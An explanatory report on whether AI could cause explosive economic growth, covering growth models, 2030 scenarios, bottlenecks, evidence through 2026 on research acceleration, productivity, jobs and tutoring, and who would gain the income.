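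Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the extreme cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). If machines do everything needed to produce goods, output rises in proportion to the number of machines, and the growth rate climbs without limit as ideas improve. If machines do all research, output can become infinite by a definite date, but only if the feedback is stronger than the rising difficulty of finding ideas. If people still have to do some essential part of the research, they limit how much gets done, and growth slows again.

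Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed studies of AI that can do essentially all work, similarly conclude that fully automating production raises the growth rate dramatically across the models they consider, even without automated research. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent treatment, is more favourable to automated research. It divides research into linked sectors, so that better software helps people design better chips, and better chips help improve software. It also includes the economic feedback in which higher output pays for more research. In its model, growth explodes if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive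 growth* states the condition in terms of money: a dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and his co-authors assume full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors. Output becomes infinite within six years. This is physically impossible, so the result is best read as extremely fast growth until some limit outside the model stops it. They also find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, which fits the table above, where output quadruples each time the remaining human share halves. The main dispute is whether automation can advance that fast, which they assume in the simulation.

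How much AI could speed up progress in AI software alone depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares how fast AI software improves with how fast the number of software researchers grows. Software is probably improving faster. If each doubling of research effort more than doubles the quality of the software, and the improved software does the research, progress accelerates even without new chips.

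That comparison measures research effort only by the number of researchers, but computing power for experiments has also grown very quickly. If much of the progress came from the additional computing power, AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips would improve software more slowly than the past record suggests.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to another common assumption, that enough weak researchers equal one strong one. That would mean some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible and distinguishes the share of research tasks AI can do from how much it produces per unit of computing on those tasks. Running a million more copies of a model helps with tasks it can already do, but does little for tasks that none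 of the copies can do.

AI companies already report that AI speeds up their own research, but a feedback loop can exist for a long time without causing runaway progress. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes, better chips have long powered the tools engineers use to design the next ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that either half of the loop can fail, because a better model may not help with the part of research that limits progress, and more research may not produce a better model.

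### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* quantifies how AI might affect the American economy by the start of 2030. It is a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the AI model Claude, although Korinek and colleagues say the views are their own. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios, which show what would follow from different assumptions.

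| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks that AI affects | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| GDP compared with a path without AI | 1.6 percent higher | 8.3 percent higher | 32.4 percent higher |
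| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year. The scenarios also differ in how many new tasks appear for people and in how much of the work AI does alone, which ranges from half in the modest scenario to 90 percent in the extreme one.

All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, when AI affected 14 percent of work tasks and people used it for about a tenth of that work. AI was therefore used in 1.4 percent of all work. Within three and a half years, that share has to triple to reach the modest scenario, grow about ninefold to reach the substantial one and grow more than twentyfold to reach the extreme one. The starting figure is conservative because it gives half weight to work in which AI only assists a person and is based partly on data from late 2025.

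The gain on each task is even less certain. Field trials and studies of leading firms point to increases of roughly 35 to 57 percent. An estimate based on people's conversations with Claude implies a nearly fivefold increase. The trials deserve more weight because they measure finished work, while the conversations leave out much of the time people spend checking and correcting the result.

More than half of the GDP gain in the substantial and extreme scenarios comes from additional capital, much of it computing equipment. In the extreme scenario, total factor productivity is 13 percent higher than without AI, and the capital stock is 56 percent larger. If investors were much slower to supply capital, the GDP gain in that scenario would be 21 percent instead of 32 percent. If they supplied any amount of capital at the current rate of return, the gain would be 43 percent. By Acemoglu's reasoning,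 GDP overstates how much better off people are, because building the extra machines uses up output they could have consumed.

Extra research adds little to growth in any of the scenarios. Even in the extreme one, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. In the model, research spending is a fixed share of GDP. If AI makes GDP a third larger, research spending also rises by a third, and ideas grow at about 2 percent a year instead of 1.67. That makes little difference over a few years, but if the extra research continued for decades, it would raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent.

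Korinek and colleagues call this finding surprising, but most of it follows from their assumptions. In their model, AI cannot speed up research by more than it speeds up the whole economy, even though writing software and analysing data are among the things it does best. Each scenario also fixes AI's progress in advance, so discoveries cannot improve AI. The model therefore cannot produce explosive growth, and they acknowledge that its estimate of AI's effect on research is probably a lower bound.

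They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. Electricians and cooks gain from AI only indirectly, as other work becomes cheaper and more workers move into their jobs. The model has no financial crises or political conflicts, and falling wages cannot reduce spending enough to cause a recession. Some of these omissions make the gains look too small and others make them look too large, so the actual gains could be above 32 percent or below 1.6 percent.

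### Can AI widen its own bottlenecks?

People who expect explosive growth answer any list of limits by arguing that automated AI researchers would solve every remaining bottleneck, even though robotics may take longer and regulation may slow the use of AI in medicine or law. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, a set of slides by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), opens with a quotation making this argument. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an economic version, in which higher output pays for the computing and data that were in short supply. The argument is plausible for most of the limits below given enough time, but some would take much longer to overcome than others.

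**Physical experiments.** *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology much more than particle physics or drug development. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years to develop, four of them before the first tests on patients. If AI eliminated those four years, the drug would still take eight. A trial that measures five-year survival has to follow patients for at least five years, however much money is spent on it.

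It can, however, pay for many more trials at once, and AI can choose better drugs to test, so fewer fail. The first new treatments might arrive only a few years sooner, but several times as many could follow. Slow experiments therefore delay the gains from automated research more than they reduce them. Accurate simulations might one day replace some trials, but researchers would first have to check their results against real trials.

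Regulation could limit how much AI speeds up growth. After results from the main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine came out in 2020, almost a month passed before a key American advisory meeting on authorising it. One possible reason is that the drug regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. AI can write an application in an hour, but only governments can shorten a notice period. COVID-19 vaccines still reached patients in under a year, while most vaccines take many years. Governments could loosen rules quickly in an emergency or if other countries were visibly pulling ahead, but they could also tighten them after an accident.

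An advanced chip factory takes years to build, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes nearly all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* separates three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, improves chip designs, or helps build more chip factories. The article estimates each loop's chance of sustaining acceleration by itself at about 50, 65 and 80 percent respectively, based on judgement rather than measurement. The factory loop has the best chance but is also the slowest, because it requires construction and installing machines. If software improvements ran out after a year or two, progress might slow for some time before new factories could speed it up again.

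**Energy.** The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. If their use doubled every year, it would pass today's world consumption in a little over six years. Computing therefore cannot keep growing that fast unless chips become far more efficient or the world builds many more power stations. The Oxford academic writes in The Korea Times that, in the meantime, demand from data centres could raise energy prices and keep interest rates high. Britain and the United States also have old power grids, and investment there is flat or falling.

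Solar power could support a lot of growth in the long run. The sunlight that reaches the ground carries several thousand times more energy than people use, and robots could install solar panels faster than today's crews. But if energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would exceed that supply in about 32 years. Unless people found ways to produce far more from each unit of energy, explosive growth could therefore last a few decades at most, though that would still be long enough to make the world unrecognisable.

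Robots are the most important part of the optimists' case, because factories, mines and power lines need physical work. Suppose robots could do every job for exactly what a worker costs today. In the calibration that Korinek and colleagues use, capital earns 11.5 percent of its value each year, and 5 percentage points of that go to replacing what wears out. An economy in which machines make more machines could then grow by at most 6.5 percent a year, even if its owners reinvested everything they earned.

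For the economy to grow by 30 percent a year while people consumed half of its output, its machines would have to produce 70 percent of their own value each year, about six times today's return. Robots and the factories that make them would need to become much cheaper than workers. That may happen, since robots that build robots would lower their own cost. An AI that can only work on a screen could help by designing the robots and writing the software that controls them, but it could not bring about the change by itself.

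**Demand for work done by people would limit growth.** Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, yet people still pay to watch human grandmasters. Many patients will also want a human nurse, and many parents a human teacher. Better machines cannot remove this limit, because the customer is paying for the person. But the limit is distant. If such work takes a tenth of spending today, the task model caps output at 100 times its present level. Well before output reached that cap, most spending would go to work done by people, and growth would slow.

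The Oxford academic sees elderly care as a more immediate drag on growth. AI may lengthen lives before it can treat dementia, and caring for more old people would draw workers away from more productive industries. But if AI has taken over much of the work in those industries, their workers are free to move into care. In the example with two groups of tasks, output rose from double to four times its original level because workers moved into work that machines could not do.

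## What has AI changed so far?

By December 2026, AI had transformed research mathematics and greatly sped up the search for security flaws in software. Its effects on economic output, jobs and schools are smaller or still disputed. More than a billion people use AI, but it does only a small part of the world's work, and national statistics can't yet show how much it adds to output.

### Proofs and software flaws

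On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 papers in which AI agents solved at least 372 of the about 4,000 long-standing mathematical problems they had tried. The average solution took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning with the company's public models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*. For 127 of the problems, OpenAI also supplied code that lets a computer check every step. It later withdrew three papers that had no such code, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*.

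Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics. In a statement quoted in Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, the organisations behind Lean and its library of theorems declared full confidence in the proof. To measure how quickly open problems are being solved, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked them by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

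The change was abrupt, as one result shows. Multiplying two square grids of numbers with n rows each takes about n^ω steps, and mathematicians have been lowering the exponent ω since 1969. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it by a total of only 0.0024, to 2.3713. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed this record and saw no sign of acceleration. Two months later, OpenAI's model cut the exponent to 2.25, a reduction about fifty times as large as those six improvements combined.

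Most of the computing in AI models is this kind of multiplication, but nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. Mathematics often takes years to reach daily life. In a CNA commentary, *From solving to ‘digesting’*, a mathematician gives the example of MRI scans, which used to require patients to lie still for half an hour or more. In the mid-2000s, researchers worked out how to build an image from far fewer measurements, which made scans much shorter. The mathematician argues that this took a deep understanding of several fields, and that such understanding could disappear if machines produce proofs nobody can follow.

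AI has had more immediate effects on software security. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares the number of flaws disclosed in widely used programs:

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | 2026 flaws credited to AI or to AI security firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 by late June | 15 |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts traffic | 6 | 39 by early August | At least 18 |
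| Firefox | 210 | 342 by early August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by mid-August | 26 |

Few of the flaws in Firefox and Microsoft products were credited to AI, so other causes, such as companies spending more on the search, may have contributed to the increase. However, people who find a flaw with AI do not always mention it. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew by 10 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 45 percent for all flaws in the same data. Attacks often come months after disclosure, so that gap may shrink.

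METR checked public records of efficiency improvements to existing methods and found no clear speed-up. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and that rate did not change in 2026. METR finds this puzzling because in January 2026 researchers reported that a simple AI model, using very little computing, had improved on the best known results in all five optimisation problems they tried. People may have spent less money on AI for the problems in the public records, or the companies may be keeping their discoveries to themselves.

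### How fast is AI improving itself?

METR also investigated one of those companies, Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, saw results from unreleased models and held about 15 interviews. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

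The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests, so that older and newer models can be placed on one scale:

1. METR measured how fast the index rose before October 2025 and how fast it has risen since.
2. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about two years of its earlier progress in one year.
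3. METR looked for causes. It is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not one of them.
4. It guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80 percent of the present acceleration.

If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then without AI the company would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace. But METR considers the 80 percent figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

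Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index may exaggerate improvement in messier work because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including every developer's models gives 1.4. The 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models.

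Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

A change in training methods could also produce a faster trend. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Their scores have risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. Reasoning models explain METR's result less well, because the first ones came out in 2024 and the earlier period already includes a year of them.

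Employees give much higher figures. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, explains that this does not mean eight times as much research, because researchers do more than write code. As a rough illustration, if code accounts for a share *a* of what a researcher produces, eight times the code multiplies output by 8^*a*, which is about 2.8 when *a* is one half and 2 when it is one third. Kwa concludes that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, but only if the new code is as good and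 as concise as the old. Some METR colleagues disagree with the analysis.

People can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet believed it had made them 20 percent faster. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but by February 2026 many programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refused probably gain the most from AI, so METR (2026) considers the new results unreliable and likely to understate the gain. It believes the tools now help more than they did in early 2025.

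### From a designed molecule to a medicine

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. This took about 18 months and produced a candidate drug in early 2021. Testing has taken far longer. A mid-stage trial of 71 patients in China lasted 12 weeks, and its results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the drug still needed a large trial.

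On 9 September 2026, Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the last stage before a company normally asks for approval. The company called this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years, in 2029 or 2030, if all goes well. Testing would then have taken eight or nine years, compared with 18 months for discovery and design.

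AI that reads medical images has reached patients sooner, because hospitals can add it to an examination they already perform. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) compared AI-supported breast screening with the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists detected 29 percent more cancers in the AI-supported group and had 44 percent fewer readings to do. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, so the number of lives saved will be smaller than the number of cancers found.

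### Many users, but few hours

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, about one person in seven worldwide, up from 100 million in 2023. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year before, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, whose revenue was growing tenfold a year, made up a growing share of the total. OpenAI's growth has since stalled. Fortune reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

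The share of work done with AI is a better guide to its economic effect than the number of users. Korinek and colleagues put that share at 1.4 percent in mid-2026. A survey for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 55 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, and that workers spent 5.7 percent of their hours using it. The 1.4 and 5.7 percent figures measure different things, since a person can have a chatbot open for an hour and get ten minutes of help from it. Large firms have adopted AI faster than small ones, as The Productivity Institute noted in its commentary on productivity data for the third quarter of 2025.

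### Is AI in the productivity figures?

Output per hour in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published that figure on 5 November, as reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over longer periods the growth looks more ordinary:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, percent a year |
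|---|---|
| Average since 1947 | 2.2 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.3 |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, as an annual rate | 3.6 |

Productivity growth in a single quarter is weak evidence, because expressing it as an annual rate multiplies any error by about four and the Bureau of Labor Statistics often revises its figures. In September, the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.4 percent, and two months later the Bureau raised this to 2.1 percent.

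Productivity has clearly grown faster since 2019 than in the twelve years before, but its growth has only returned to the average since 1947, according to the Greek business site Newmoney. The timing also weakens the case for crediting AI. The current period began three years before ChatGPT came out. Growth was strongest in 2024, according to the revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, and has slowed since, while AI use has spread. AI could still be contributing more to growth each year if other sources have weakened.

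Output per hour can rise for many reasons, such as workers getting better equipment or moving from badly run firms to well-run ones. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) lists more efficient firms, better allocation of workers and early effects of AI as possible explanations for recent growth, but the official figures can't show how much each contributed. Spending on data centres also complicates the figures, because building them counts as output before the computers inside have helped anyone work.

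If AI was used in 1.4 percent of work in mid-2026 and made that work 35 to 57 percent more productive, the range that Korinek and colleagues take from field trials and leading firms, it raised overall productivity by 0.5 to 0.8 percent. Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since 2019 instead of 1.5, which has left it about 4.7 percent higher than it would have been. By this rough calculation, AI explains between a tenth and a sixth of that 4.7 percent.

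Bick and his co-authors get a larger estimate by asking workers how much time AI saves them. In August 2025, the reported savings added up to 1.6 percent of all working hours, so they calculate that generative AI may have raised productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's launch. They also found that productivity had grown more in industries where workers reported saving more time. But those industries differ in other ways, and workers can badly misjudge the time they save, as METR's programmers did. Workers may also spend the saved time on something other than producing more. Even so, AI has plausibly raised productivity by around 1 percent in total so far, which is more than sceptics would have expected from so few hours of use.

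In the same release, labour's share of output fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. It has been declining since about 2000, so most of the fall happened before companies used generative AI. Over the past year, hourly pay rose 1.0 percent after adjusting for consumer prices, while output per hour rose 2.1 percent. AI may be contributing to the gap, but no one has shown that it is.

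### What GDP leaves out

Economic statistics don't record the benefit people get from free chatbots, such as help understanding a letter from the tax office. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) tried to value this benefit by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98. Across about 82 million users, that comes to roughly $97 billion a year, equal to 0.3 percent of American GDP.

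Answers about a hypothetical payment may not match what people would do with real money. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Companies pay for AI that annoys or deceives people, and the estimate does not subtract that harm. But AI has improved and gained many more users since that survey, so the benefit today could be considerably larger.

### Young workers in three countries

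Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen 19 percent relative to that of their peers, according to *No Widespread Displacement*, a paper that Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published in August 2026. A year earlier, they had found a relative decline of 13 percent, using payroll records covering millions of workers. A relative decline can occur without anyone losing a job, if firms just hire fewer graduates. For example, if employment of young people grew by 10 percent in other occupations and fell by 11 percent in the exposed ones, the relative decline would be 19 percent.

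French data point to this kind of slowdown. The Banque de France found in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in the total number employed. The pattern is weaker in Canada. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs that AI hardly affects, according to the news site Head Topics.

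The Canadian result suggests that AI is not to blame for every graduate who can't find work, since employers everywhere hire fewer new staff when the economy slows. A general slowdown would not explain the American gap, because the study compares exposed jobs with less exposed ones, but a slump concentrated in exposed jobs might. Technology companies, for example, hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. AI probably accounts for some of the American gap, particularly if the gap has kept widening long after those events, but the studies do not show how much.

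Whatever is happening to young people has not spread to the whole labour market. American employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026, little changed from the month before, and job openings rose to 7.5 million. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers to official records and found that chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours through 2024. Today's AI agents can do far more than the chatbots of 2024, so the finding may be out of date.

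### Three trials of AI tutors

In Sierra Leone, teachers led eight weeks of lessons with a tutor based on Google's Gemini. Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year. A gain of that size moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, though the strongest pupils gained the most.

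Philip Oreopoulos and his co-author Low found much less in *One Click Away* (August 2026), a trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils who used the Khan Academy learning site with an AI tutor made small gains, but so did pupils who used it without one. Pupils who had the tutor rarely opened it, which probably explains why it made little difference.

The third trial covered courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university. Liu and colleagues (October 2026) compared sections of the same course and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

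These results can all be right. In Sierra Leone a teacher made sure that pupils used the tutor, while in Tennessee it was easy to ignore. The university students may have let the AI do work they needed to practise themselves. An earlier experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, supports that explanation. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems but scored 17 percent lower in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm. AI tutors can clearly help some pupils learn, but students who are given access to one don't reliably learn more.

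### Two readings of the same figures

A total contribution of around 1 percent to American productivity is consistent with two very different futures. AI may be a useful tool that works best where answers are easy to check, and its effects may level off as firms run out of such work. Or its use may be growing so fast that its small effects now will become large in a few years.

The scenarios for 2030 by Korinek and colleagues show how long the two would look alike. If the share of work done with AI grew by the same factor every year from 1.4 percent in mid-2026, it would develop as follows:

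| Share of work done with AI | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest scenario | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 4 percent |
| Substantial scenario | 2.6 percent | 4.8 percent | 12 percent |
| Extreme scenario | 3.4 percent | 8.1 percent | 30 percent |

In mid-2027 the difference between the modest and substantial scenarios would be less than one percent of all work, and surveys already disagree by more than that. By mid-2028 the difference should be large enough to detect with a survey that repeats the same questions every year. It will take longer to show in productivity figures, because their normal yearly swings are larger than AI's present effect, and a firm that spends months reorganising around AI may look less productive before it looks more productive.

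Several other observations would count as evidence for the steep path:

- METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic keeps rising well above 2. A pace that stays near 2 would suggest a single step up, although Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure.
- AI starts to break records where METR saw no acceleration, such as in chess programs, and speeds up laboratory science as well as mathematics.
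- Productivity grows by more than 3 percent a year for several years, with the fastest growth in the industries that use AI most. The gain also has to show up in total factor productivity, because growth that came only from building data centres would end when the building did.
- Prices fall for services that AI can provide, such as bookkeeping and routine legal work.
- The employment gap spreads from new graduates to experienced workers, and total employment in exposed jobs begins to fall.

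If most of these are still missing in 2029 even though AI models have kept improving, the modest reading will be much more likely. Productivity growth of 2 percent in 2027 would not establish it, because growth that year could be about the same under either reading.

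## If AI makes societies much richer, will most people benefit?

A much richer society could make nearly everyone better off, but growth alone will not ensure that. In the fastest-growing of the three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues set out for 2030, workers as a group end up with almost exactly the income they would have had without AI. Nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

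Gains can reach a household in four ways:

| Route | How AI could help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | People produce more with AI tools, and richer customers buy more of their work | Machines replace workers, who then compete for the remaining jobs |
| Prices | Software, legal help and medical advice become cheap | Rents and energy bills rise |
| Ownership | Pensions and shares pay more | Many people own little or nothing |
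| Taxes and public services | Governments collect more and spend it on benefits or hospitals | Profits arise in another country or escape tax |

### When does automation raise wages?

A company that uses AI to answer customers' emails needs fewer people for that work. Because its costs fall, it may expand and hire people for other work, or cut prices, leaving customers more to spend elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that it may also raise pay, shorten hours or keep the savings. Workers therefore do best when automation makes what they still produce more valuable, as it did for Britain's hand weavers when machines could spin yarn but not weave it.

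Average pay also depends on how readily investors build the machines. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, the whole productivity gain goes either to wages or to the owners of capital. Since workers start with 60 percent of income,

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the rental price of capital ≈ rise in total factor productivity

In the substantial scenario, productivity rises by about 3.2 percent. If investors supplied all the data centres needed for AI without asking for a higher return, wages would rise by 3.2 ÷ 0.6, or more than 5 percent. Instead, the rental price of capital rises by 4.6 percent. That uses up 1.8 of the 3.2 points, so wages rise by only 1.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 2 percent.

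Wages fall if capital becomes so expensive that its owners take more than the whole gain from automation. This is most likely when machines take over many jobs but do them only slightly more cheaply than people did, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" automation. With self-checkout tills, for example, the shop saves on cashiers, but customers do the scanning themselves and groceries hardly get cheaper.

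| How readily investors supply capital | Average wage, substantial scenario | Average wage, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctantly | 1.6 percent lower | 9.2 percent lower |
| As in the main scenarios | 2.1 percent higher | 9.7 percent higher |
| Without limit, at today's return | 5.6 percent higher | 30.1 percent higher |

The table compares wages in 2030 with what they would be without AI. The same technology can raise or lower average pay, and nobody has measured how readily investors would supply capital in an AI boom.

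### Who gets the extra income in 2030?

| In 2030, compared with a path without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share (60 percent without AI) | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Pay in cognitive occupations | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
| Pay in all other occupations | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |
| Total labour income | +0.6 percent | +1.4 percent | +0.5 percent |
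| Total capital income | +3.1 percent | +18.9 percent | +81.4 percent |
| Unemployment (3.8 percent without AI) | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

Cognitive occupations are management, professional, sales and office jobs. The extreme scenario is easiest to follow if GDP without AI is set at 100:

1. Without AI, workers would receive 60 and the owners of capital 40.
2. With AI, GDP is 132.4. Workers receive 45.2 percent of it, which is 59.8, and owners receive 72.6.
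3. Workers therefore have the same total as before, apart from a small difference due to rounding, and owners have all the growth.

The average wage is 9.7 percent higher in this scenario, but so many more people are out of work that total earnings hardly change. People in cognitive jobs would have earned about 37 of the 60 without AI. They now earn about 26, because their pay is lower and more than a fifth of their jobs have gone. Almost all of the difference goes to electricians, cooks and others whose work AI cannot yet do.

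These other workers would probably gain less than the model suggests. It assumes that an accountant who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage at once. But studies find that displaced workers who get new jobs lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which would threaten the occupations that gain most.

There would be enough money to compensate the people who lose income. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, and everyone else would still have about 50 percent more than they would without AI. Smaller gains can be harder to share. Korinek and colleagues describe a worse case in which AI advances as in the substantial scenario, but no new tasks emerge for people and investors supply little capital. GDP is then 7.2 percent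 higher, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

### Wages when machines can do all essential work

People are still necessary for most jobs in the 2030 scenarios. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what would happen later if machines could do any job given enough computing power and the supply of computing kept growing. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while live music is probably supplementary.

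In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. People can still do some of it too, but an employer will pay them no more than the cost of the computing they save:

highest possible wage = A × c

Here c is the computing needed to do the worker's job and A is the value of what one more unit of computing can produce. If replacing a nurse for an hour would use computing that could otherwise produce $40 of output, the nurse can earn up to $40 an hour. If the economy doubles its computing, output roughly doubles too, but the nurse still earns no more than $40 an hour. Supplementary work pays less than the value of the computing needed to replace it, because otherwise firms would automate it.

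Labour's share of income therefore cannot exceed C ÷ (C + Q), where C is the amount of computing needed to do all human work and Q is the amount that machines do. When Q is 99 times C, workers receive at most 1 percent of income.

That could be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion people perform at least 8 × 10^25. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing at about 10^22. On these figures, AI computing would have to grow about 800,000-fold before labour's share fell to 1 percent, which would take about twenty years if it doubled every year. But a machine may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job, in which case the share would fall much sooner. Physical work may take longer to automate, because seeing and handling objects takes a lot of computing even though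 people find it easy.

Restrepo also finds that total wages would not fall below their level before machines could do such work. If they did, some workers could set up a zone without AI, produce things in the old way and earn the old wages. The argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that AI companies have made expensive. Restrepo replies that wages and rents together would still not fall, but a worker who rents a flat could still be worse off.

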